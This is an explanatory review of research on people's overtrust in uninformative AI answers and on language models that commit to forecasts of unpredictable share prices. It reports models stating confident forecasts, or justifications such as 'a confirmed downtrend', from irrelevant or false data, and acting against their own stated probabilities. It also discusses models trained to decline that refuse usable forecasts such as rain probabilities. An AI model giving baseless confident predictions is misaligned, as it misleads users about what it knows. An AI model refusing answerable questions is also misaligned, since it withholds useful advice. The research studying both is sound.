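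Even a forecaster who knows only the base rates can get a good Brier score on the easy questions, so an average over all the sources hides failures on the hard ones. A system that scores 0.25 on share prices and 0.11 on each of the other four sources averages about 0.14, roughly the score of Murphy's system on dataset questions. A user who saw only that average might trust the system's share forecasts, even though they were no better than coin flips. Murphy calculates that differences in question difficulty explain 62% of the variation in performance.

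AI forecasting performance also varies by subject on other types of question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every AI model tested did better on politics and governance than on economics and finance.

### Who benefits from a repeated price

An AI forecast can be accurate without adding information beyond market prices, and accuracy may be all a user needs. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

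Suppose the market correctly gives a 90% chance of a rate cut and the AI repeats that figure. A home buyer who would otherwise have guessed 50% improves their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09 by using the forecast, and may choose a better time to fix a mortgage rate. The same forecast is redundant for a bond trader who has already seen the market price.

Many useful questions have no market price to copy. Alexander notes that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions of general interest, so a supplier who wants to know whether a particular factory will close is unlikely to find a market on it. An AI forecast could help that supplier if it is more accurate than a prediction based only on how often similar factories close.

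## When people defer to AI answers that carry no information

An AI system that forecasts elections well may be unable to predict next month's share price, yet sound equally confident about both. Several groups of researchers have tested how people respond to worthless answers by giving them AI answers that were wrong, random or invented. Most of these experiments concerned facts or quick judgements, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to forecasts.

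### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as what animal decorates the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* and what colour the turtle is in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving a blank. In each of five experiments, about half the participants, chosen at random, had access to an AI's answers.

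The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name participants never saw. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model mostly invented its answers. It replied live in the first experiment, and in the others participants saw one of three saved replies to each question. For the pirate ship, the saved replies were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, while the correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

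In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. The researchers reported accuracy only for these three experiments.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: live replies | 36% | 6% | | |
| 2: saved replies | 44% | 3% | | |
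| 3: no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3: stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4: no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4: stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5: no stakes, AI reply always visible | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5: stakes, AI reply always visible | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI almost stopped declining to answer, and they also gave fewer correct answers. Without stakes, the number of correct answers fell from about 1.7 out of six to 0.6. The AI must therefore have displaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given, because turning "I don't know" into wrong answers would not have changed that number. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when there were no stakes.

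Many participants probably copied the AI. Of the 18 saved replies, one (a green turtle) counts as correct under the researchers' scoring rules, and another (white football shirts with blue trim, when the real ones were white and red) might count. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have been right 6% to 11% of the time, close to the 7% to 11% for the groups without stakes.

The payment rule makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Participants without AI were fairly close to that threshold, getting 42% to 45% of the questions they attempted right, while those with AI got only 15% to 18% right. Under the rule, participants with AI would lose an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without it.

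Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, where they saw a reminder of the payment rule at every question, they asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. The share of correct answers among people with AI rose by 5 to 7 percentage points across the three experiments. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Larger stakes might have had more effect.

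In the fifth experiment, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do above search results. This barely changed how often people declined, probably because those who had to ask for replies had asked for most of them anyway.

These results are weaker evidence about worthless forecasts than they may appear. The advice was worse than uninformative, because it led people away from correct answers. Participants also had good reason to expect an AI to know facts about films. Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest one, about the car a character drives, but were often right on the others. Someone who is 30% sure of an answer and believes the AI is right 75% of the time should use the AI's answer. With a better model, declining less often might have been an improvement.

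Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer. This is plausible for other obscure facts, but less certain for questions that people know nobody can answer, since most people in the coin-flip experiments declined to buy predictions.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested random advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "ally" and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

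The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. The table shows what happened when it disagreed.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

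This is a clear case of spurious influence, since the robot's replies were unrelated to the right answer and still changed most of the judgements they contradicted. The robot disagreed about half the time, so across all rounds it lowered accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

People were more likely to change their answer when they were unsure of it. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it were more capable, but they had no evidence that it was.

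They did have a clue that it was not. If a participant is right with probability a, the robot is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, then

disagreement rate = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r

A participant who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a perfect robot in 28% of rounds and with an equally accurate robot in about 40%. The rate reaches 50% only if the robot is guessing. More generally, when two advisers disagree on half of all yes-or-no questions, at least one is doing no better than chance. But participants did not know their own accuracy, and 12 rounds are too few to identify a guessing robot reliably from how often it disagrees. A robot as accurate as the participant would disagree at least six times in about a third of sessions.

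The robot's appearance mattered little. Online, people changed 68% of the contradicted answers when the robot had a human-like face and body, and 65% when it was a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. That makes the result more relevant to chatbots. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as often to a stranger who seemed competent.

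People may also resist AI advice more when it concerns morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. However, the study relied on participants' own explanations, and people can be influenced without noticing.

### Giving up a dollar because of an AI's prediction

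The film questions and the drone images already had correct answers when people saw them. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) instead studied how people respond when they believe an AI has predicted their next choice. Its four experiments, with 1,305 participants, adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

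A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. The researchers explain that an AI has already predicted the participant's choice, and that Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted the participant would take only Box B, or nothing if it predicted they would take both. The participant's choice can't change what is in the boxes.

| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
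|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in either column. But someone who trusts the prediction may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually find it empty.

In fact, no AI predicted anything. In the first experiment, Box B always contained $3. The control groups had the same boxes, but the researchers told them that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in Box B.

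In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second experiment, with 601 people, 42% to 45% did so in the AI group and 15% in the random group. Some of the AI group had first chatted with GPT-4.1, which was told to profile their attitude to risk and end by claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no noticeable difference.

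Combining the two experiments, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who did not. The proportion who gave it up differed by a smaller factor. Across both experiments, it was about 43% with the AI label and 18% without it, or 2.4 times as high.

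The researchers also report that this behaviour reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on whether Box B is assumed to be always full or always empty. If 43% of people each give up $1, the average loss is 43 cents, which is 10.7% of the $4 that both boxes pay when Box B is full and 42.9% of the $1 they pay when it is empty. Both figures compare the AI group with a group in which everyone takes both boxes. But 18% of the random group also gave up the dollar, so the AI label accounts for only about 25 cents of the loss, or 6% to 25% of earnings.

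### Whether taking one box was reasonable

Naito and Shirado do not call the choice irrational, because taking only Box B can make sense if the predictor is accurate. If p is the probability that the prediction matches the choice, whichever choice the participant makes, the expected payments are

only Box B: p × $3

both boxes: $1 + (1 − p) × $3

The first is larger when p is above two-thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is right. Many argue that a person should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because the boxes' contents are already fixed.

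Even if the calculation is right, it does not justify what the average participant did. In the second experiment, people in the AI groups estimated the predictor's accuracy at 62% to 63%. At 62.5%, taking only Box B has an expected value of $1.88, less than the $2.13 for taking both. Some people must have given estimates above two-thirds, but those who took only Box B did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both.

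The researchers had told participants nothing about the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that always predicted "both boxes" would have been right for about 57% of people in the AI groups, so an estimate of 62% is not absurd. But that predictor would leave Box B empty for everyone, and anyone who took only that box would get nothing. Taking one box is worthwhile only if the predictor can distinguish the people who will do so from those who won't, and participants had no evidence that it could.

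Participants' explanations also suggest that some did not trust the AI at all. One expected the AI to judge them risk-averse and decided to do the opposite of its prediction. But if the AI had predicted the cautious choice of both boxes, Box B would be empty and doing the opposite would earn nothing. This participant may have been trying to outwit the AI without working through the payments. Naito and Shirado propose instead that people treat the prediction and their own choice as linked. Using a statistical model, they estimate an 83% probability that the link was stronger with an AI than with a random device, which gives the idea some support but, as they acknowledge, is not decisive.

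In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell from 51% in the first round to 31% in the last. The paper overstates this result by describing it as persistence after five failed predictions. Participants had seen only four predictions when they made their fifth choice, and the prediction had been right whenever they took both boxes. Still, almost a third gave up the dollar after finding Box B empty four times in a row.

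The effect also occurs when the prediction comes from a human expert. In the third experiment, 303 people considered hypothetical situations, such as whether to attend an interview at one company while waiting to hear from another. The second company had already decided whether to make an offer, based on a prediction of whether the candidate would interview elsewhere, so turning down the interview could no longer affect that decision. Across three such situations, 27% of people gave up the available benefit, such as the interview, when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

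### Believing invented predictions

In the Newcomb experiments, people never saw the prediction before choosing. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people predictions about themselves and asked whether they believed them. Participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 in virtual money. They then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, personality psychology and an AI that had analysed their play.

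The researchers had written the predictions in advance. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

The typical validity rating for favourable AI predictions was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Astrology predictions were rated 0.7 points lower, and personality predictions about the same as the AI's. Unfavourable predictions were rated 1.2 points lower than favourable ones from the same source, which puts the AI's at about 3.9, near the middle of the scale. People therefore tended to believe the invented AI predictions mainly when they were favourable.

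People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people treat AI somewhat like a superstition. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of paranormal belief rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points higher. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were not significantly more sceptical.

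A simpler explanation for much of the link between astrology and AI is that the three predictions had different openings but made almost the same statements about the investor. Anyone who already thought of themselves as rational with money had a reason to agree with all three. The experiment also included no genuine predictions, so it cannot show how much more people would have believed a forecast that used their data. Nobody had to act on the predictions, so a high rating may have had no effect on how anyone invested.

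### Rejecting useful forecasts in uncertain situations

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some of these, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the outcome became less predictable, more of them chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

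Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to the way people judge errors. Most people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2, but much less about the difference between errors of 10 and 12. They will therefore accept a larger average error for a better chance of being exactly right.

For example, suppose an algorithm always misses by 5 units, while a person is exactly right 30% of the time and otherwise misses by 10. The person's average error is 7, so the algorithm is better on average. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm's average dissatisfaction is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the person's is 0.7 × √10 ≈ 2.21, which makes the person slightly preferable.

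The newer work here includes no direct replication of the finding about rejected algorithms, but *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies that support the explanation. When people predicted a number, they tended to choose the single most likely value, even though choosing the average would have reduced large errors. They also preferred predictive models built to be exactly right more often.

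This preference could make worthless forecasts more attractive. When an outcome is nearly unpredictable, the best forecast is usually close to the baseline. It sounds unimpressive and will often be slightly wrong, while a chatbot's bold target price seems to offer a chance of being exactly right. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies chose between a bold chatbot and a modest baseline, but it would explain how the same person could reject a good algorithm and follow a bad one.

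Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, so people don't generally distrust algorithms either. In the drone task, the alternative to the algorithm was people's own memory, in which they had little confidence, while in the forecasting tasks it was their own prediction, which they hoped might be perfect.

### From experiments to everyday use

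The drone experiments give the strongest evidence of spurious influence, because the advice was random and people changed their decisions after receiving it. The Newcomb experiments show that merely believing in a prediction can affect a decision. But none of these experiments gave people an AI forecast of something they knew was unpredictable, such as next month's share price, and let them answer that nobody could know.

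Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open how people learn from a chatbot they use every day. An assistant that has correctly answered a hundred questions about recipes and tax forms has earned some trust, which a user may extend to its share forecasts. The researchers note that they did not test an AI that is usually right. On the other hand, everyday users can check an answer elsewhere or ask the chatbot how it knows, and the researchers did not record whether participants consulted other sources.

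Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing misplaced trust by making people think before they see the AI's recommendation and by showing it only on request. The experiments give reason to doubt that either measure is enough. Most of the drone participants changed their answer when the robot contradicted them, even though they had already committed to it. In the film experiments, people who could choose whether to see the AI's answer asked for it on most questions and declined almost as rarely as those who saw it automatically.

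Telling people that a particular question has no predictable answer might work better. With a small change to the film experiments, researchers could test this. They could replace some of the film questions with questions about future share prices, tell half of the participants that such prices are close to a random walk, and see whether that half is more willing to say "I don't know" even when shown an AI's answer.

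## Whether language models decline to predict the unknowable

An AI system could prevent some misplaced trust by declining to predict things that nobody can know. Language models can do this. Aggarwal (2026) tested 12 of them in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*. When a prompt described a coin as fair, the models almost always recognised that earlier flips don't help predict the next one. They were less consistent about share prices, which are nearly as unpredictable over short periods.

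### Answer, search or decline

In the main experiment, each model acted as an analyst's assistant whose client wanted to know whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The model had to give its best guess at the direction with a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline by telling the client that no tool or analysis could reliably predict the outcome.

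Aggarwal used 40 cases, and the price rose in half of them. All the dates came after the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Aggarwal treats declining as the correct choice and both answering and searching as mistakes. Searching is a mistake because no website can report a future price, but only answering counts as "commitment".

Every model received each case more than once, with different amounts of market data. The full panel contained the current and earlier price, a label for the state of the market, and technical indicators, such as moving averages, that traders calculate from past prices and volumes.

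| Data shown with the question | Chose to answer |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and the price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
| Full panel | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different company or asset | 3.5% |

Each row covers about 480 decisions. In a smaller test with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency cases, the share of answers rose from zero with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

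Aggarwal ran similar tests on cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, sports fixtures, and rain ten days ahead. The tests included control questions that the models could answer from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. Without these controls, a model that declined everything would have had a perfect score. No model declined a control question, and the 12 models made one mistake in 859 answers, so they could evidently read the panels.

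The controls were very easy, however. The models only had to compare numbers they were given, while every unpredictable question asked about the future. An assistant that refused to discuss the future would do very well on these three tests, but it would withhold a lot of good advice. A more useful test would add future events that forecasters can predict with some skill, such as tomorrow's weather or an election with a clear favourite.

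### Real and invented market data

A model might answer more often with a full panel because the numbers contain real, if weak, evidence. To test this, Aggarwal showed the same 12 models 24 market events with panels that were partly or wholly false. Aggarwal took the false figures from the same asset on other dates and adjusted them so that nothing looked inconsistent.

| Data shown | All 12 models | Three Claude models |
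|---|---|---|
| Thin panel | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, false indicators | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full panel, every number false | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The paper sometimes describes the first row as "no panel at all", but the thin panel included the price, its recent change and two indicators. So the 24.5% cannot be compared with the 6.5% for a bare question in the main experiment.

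Models answered about as often when given wholly false panels as when given real ones. The difference was −0.8 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.5 to +2.7. Aggarwal counts differences within five points as equivalent, but chose that margin after seeing an estimate. Several models also either always answered or never did, which pulls the average difference towards zero. Anthropic's three Claude models accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in answering from the thin panel to the full real one. The other nine models' answer rate rose only from about 32% to 37%.

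Aggarwal concludes that models answer because of how authoritative the presentation is, not because of the information in it. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because a model that wrongly believed technical indicators could predict prices would also respond equally to real and false ones, since it couldn't tell them apart. The main experiment gives a reason to prefer the second explanation. The models almost never answered when shown an equally professional-looking panel for the wrong company, so data apparently has to look relevant as well as authoritative.

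On either explanation, a model's willingness to answer doesn't indicate whether its data is useful for the prediction. If a chatbot refuses to give a forecast but gives one after the user pastes in a page of charts, the charts may still have no predictive value.

### Large differences between models

The averages hide wide differences between the models. The table shows what ten of them did with the fullest data on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, over 72 decisions per model. It leaves out Qwen3.7-plus and Llama 3.3 70B because 53% and 24% of their responses, respectively, were unreadable.

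| Model | Answered | Declined | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 19% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 26% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

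Larger models were not better at declining. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, never answered, while the much more capable Opus 4.8 usually answered.

The ranking isn't stable, though. In the test with real and false panels, Haiku answered 46% of the questions with a full real panel, while Opus answered 12.5%. A model that declines to predict one market may therefore predict another, so users cannot rely on a model's reputation for caution. Developers have also released newer models since this test.

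### How misleading the answers were

A response counted as committed whether it gave a 51% or a 90% chance of a rise. With the full panel in the main experiment, only 7.5% of responses gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. So most of the 54.0% that committed were within 15 points of 50%, and a client who heard "53%" would have been close to the right baseline.

Even mild forecasts can change a decision. The forecasts differed from 50% by an average of 7.7 points. In the £50 bet with a £5 fee from the first section, a user breaks even at 55%, so someone who believed a forecast of 57.7% would expect to make £2.70. If the outcome is a coin flip, they would lose £5 on average. The wording could also persuade people more than the number. One model's answer included the justification that Bitcoin was in "a confirmed downtrend", based on indicators from the wrong date.

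With the fullest data, the models answered 55.7% of the rain questions, compared with 34.7% for cryptocurrencies and 36.8% for sports, but rain is partly predictable. The weather data included a probability of rain from an ensemble forecast, which runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and has some skill ten days ahead. If that probability is 24% and well calibrated, a model that repeats it can expect a Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. Aggarwal acknowledges that repeating the probability may be the right response, even though the test counts it as a failure. The sports questions have a similar weakness, since many matches have a favourite and Aggarwal did not check the results.

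Aggarwal makes the stronger claim that the probabilities in the share forecasts pointed the wrong way. The 257 answers given with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. When the models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, the share rose only 35% of the time. When they gave 35% to 45%, it rose 67% of the time.

Most of this could be bad luck. Forecasts that average 7.7 points from 50% would be expected to score around 0.26 on coin flips. The rest of the excess comes from the directional calls, only 36% of which were right. The 257 answers covered only 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, mostly by predicting that recent movements would continue. With 40 independent coin flips, a hit rate at least this far from 50%, in either direction, would occur about one time in 12. The cases may provide even less evidence than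 40 independent ones, since shares tend to rise and fall together.

The paper reports that, in random pairs of one case that rose and one that fell, the models gave the higher probability to the case that rose only 35% of the time, with a 95% interval from 28% to 41%. Aggarwal says the paper's intervals allow for several models answering the same case. But a standard formula that treats all 257 answers as independent gives almost exactly this interval, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

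The direction of the error is plausible, because language models also extrapolated recent returns in the earlier tests of stock picking, and those returns tended to reverse. But 40 cases are too few to justify betting against a chatbot's forecasts. It is safer to conclude that the forecasts showed no sign of predictive value.

### Asking first whether anyone could know

Aggarwal then added a paragraph to the prompt telling the models to classify each question before choosing an action. With the full panel, the models called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and the share of answers fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long paragraph telling them to be thorough and diligent reduced the share only to 47.6%, so the improvement did not come simply from a longer prompt. Classifying first did not measurably worsen results on answerable questions.

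Once a model had called an outcome irreducibly uncertain, it almost never predicted it (0.9% of such cases with the full panel). These predictions therefore account for less than one percentage point of the remaining 10.2%. Nearly all the rest must have come from the tenth of cases that the models did not classify as irreducibly uncertain, almost all of which they seem to have answered. The check largely solves the problem, but only when the model classifies the question correctly.

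Aggarwal interprets the result as a gap between judgement and action, in which models can recognise an unpredictable question but don't use that knowledge unless prompted. This fits the evidence, but the instruction may have produced the judgement instead of revealing it, just as asking a person "could anyone know this?" may make them notice something they would otherwise have missed. Either way, the remedy for a user is to ask the model whether the question can be predicted.

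The evidence that the models' beliefs stayed constant is less convincing. According to Aggarwal, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points as the models received more data, while the share of questions they answered rose by 48 points. But the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. That would leave about 31 forecasts made without data, probably by the models most willing to answer, to compare with 257 from a wider group, so the two averages may describe different sets of models.

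The wording of the three-option prompt also affects the result. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that reminding the model that 50 meant a coin flip, or offering an option labelled "unknowable", suppressed the effect, and left such wording out. Leaving it out is reasonable for studying how models behave without a hint, but the 54.0% then describes only one prompt, and small changes to that prompt can greatly reduce it.

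No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments by early December 2026. Aggarwal has released all the models' responses, so other researchers can at least check the calculations.

Related studies make it more believable that a model's actions can differ from its judgements. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for probabilities on Metaculus questions, then asked them to bet at the market's odds. No model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time. Yet six of the seven always bet on the right side of a fair coin toss when the market's odds implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads.

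Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet more consistently with their stated probabilities. The correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25 across four versions of the betting test. With only seven models, these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that developers need to test a model's recommendations as well as its stated probabilities. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern for unsolvable problems. The models showed internal signs of recognising that a problem had no solution, but their answers often left this out.

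### Investment choices after irrelevant images

Real share prices have no agreed probabilities against which to check a model's judgement. Zheng (2026) avoided this problem in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* by using an invented share whose probabilities can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Eight GPT models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock paid $10 with a probability of 75%, and a "bad" one with a probability of 25%. The type was equally likely to be good or bad and stayed the same for six rounds. If the stock has paid $10 in k of n rounds, the probability that it is good is

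P(good) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The probability that the stock is good is 75% after one gain in one round and 90% after two gains in two rounds. If p is this probability, the stock's expected payment is 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%, so to maximize expected payment, a model should still choose the bond after one gain and switch to the stock after two.

Before each choice, the model saw an image and described the events or memories it brought to mind. The images ranged from happy to distressing and included sports, weather and financial scenes. The instructions said the images had nothing to do with the investment.

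Zheng estimates that moving from the most negative to the most positive images raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The correct figure is about 15 points, because the estimate multiplies the effect of one step by ten, but the first and last of the ten image groups are only nine steps apart. The models' stated probabilities barely changed with the images and stayed close to the correct values. Choices based on those probabilities would have earned significantly more.

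The order of the questions explains part of this contrast. The models chose an investment soon after describing the image, but gave their probability only after seeing how the stock had performed. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image had a small but significant effect on the probability too. But images still affected the choices much more than the probabilities. Even without images, the models chose the stock more often than their probabilities justified.

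These results support Aggarwal's point that a sensible probability does not guarantee a sensible recommendation. But they come from a different task, in which models could not decline and the data did contain useful information. The effect was also weaker in the newer GPT-5 models. Still, a user who has been chatting about a holiday or a football victory has some reason to open a new conversation before asking for investment advice.

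### Unknown facts and unpredictable outcomes

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly whether models decline to answer, giving 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

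A good assistant should ask the dog's owner for the dog's weight, because knowing it would make the question answerable. The client in Aggarwal's experiment cannot supply next week's share price, so asking for more data would delay the answer without changing it and might suggest that more data could help.

The term "aleatoric uncertainty" can be confusing because some researchers use it for unclear questions. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) apply it to questions such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", which becomes answerable once the user names the sport. A model that detects this kind of ambiguity may still fail to recognise when a clear question is about an unpredictable event.

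In AbstentionBench, models did best on questions to which nobody knows the answer, with a nearly perfect score on one set of these, but they often failed on other kinds. Their success on questions nobody can answer agrees with Aggarwal's finding that models usually declined when they saw only the question. AbstentionBench did not test whether models would still decline after seeing a page of relevant-looking data.

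The two studies also define declining differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. A reply such as "perhaps 52%, but nobody can really know" could therefore count as abstention in their study and as commitment in Aggarwal's. Kirichenko and colleagues also used another language model to classify each response, and its classifications matched human judgement 88% of the time.

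A model may know a great deal and still guess when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy counts only right answers, so this ranking doesn't show whether the model guesses or declines on questions it can't answer.

The test's net score accounts for guessing, but it isn't designed for unpredictable outcomes. Artificial Analysis rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for declining, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that guessed at coin flips would score zero on average, the same as one that declined them all. The penalty discourages guesses that are probably wrong, but it doesn't discourage predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, because that prediction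 is about as likely to be right as wrong.

### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unpredictable questions. The 540 training examples mostly concerned dice, coins, jars and timers, and none involved shares, cryptocurrencies or weather. Half of the unpredictable examples included detailed but useless data. Aggarwal paired these with examples in which the data determined the answer, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever a question included data.

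On the original 40 share cases, the trained model never chose to answer, even with the full panel, though zero out of 40 is compatible with a true answer rate of up to about 9%. When it saw only two prices, it asked to search in 27 of the 40 cases rather than declining. Aggarwal's main comparison is with the 12 larger models, which answered 54.0% of the time, so it doesn't isolate how much the training changed the small model.

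For the other topics, Aggarwal used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of unpredictable questions declined − share of answerable questions declined

A model scores 100 if it declines only the unpredictable questions, and zero if it declines everything or nothing. Six training runs scored 62 to 100 on cryptocurrencies, 83 to 100 on sports, and 75 to 100 on weather.

Aggarwal tested whether the model had only learned to decline questions about the future. The test included answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. This is good evidence that it learned more than a rule about the future tense, although words such as "fair" and "covered" may have helped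 it recognize the unanswerable questions.

The training worked much less reliably when the prompt allowed only a decision and a probability, with no explanation. In some runs, the model then asked to search instead of declining, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89% or more to between 46% and 78%. In one run of a variant with 516 examples, the model answered all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions that included the fullest data. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 percentage points from 50%, further than those of the 12 larger models in the main experiment. Some questions differed between the prompts with and without explanations, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

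More reasoning does not always help. In AbstentionBench, models trained to reason through problems declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded definite answers. Reasoning probably helps most when the model has also learned that declining can be correct. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved abstention.

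A high J on weather is also a doubtful achievement, because the trained model scored well by refusing to use a rain forecast that probably had some predictive value. A model trained to treat every uncertain event as unknowable would avoid giving worthless forecasts but would also withhold useful ones.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately could avoid this. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model that answered with confidence p as follows:

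reward if right = 2p − p²

reward if wrong = −p²

If a model states probability p and its true chance of being right is c, its expected reward is 2cp − p², which is highest when p equals c. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which is 50% for a coin flip. Aggarwal's training examples, in contrast, contained only probabilities of 10% and 90%. When the prompt left no room to reason, the model trained on them was right on 57% of the answerable questions it attempted but stated an average confidence of 84%.

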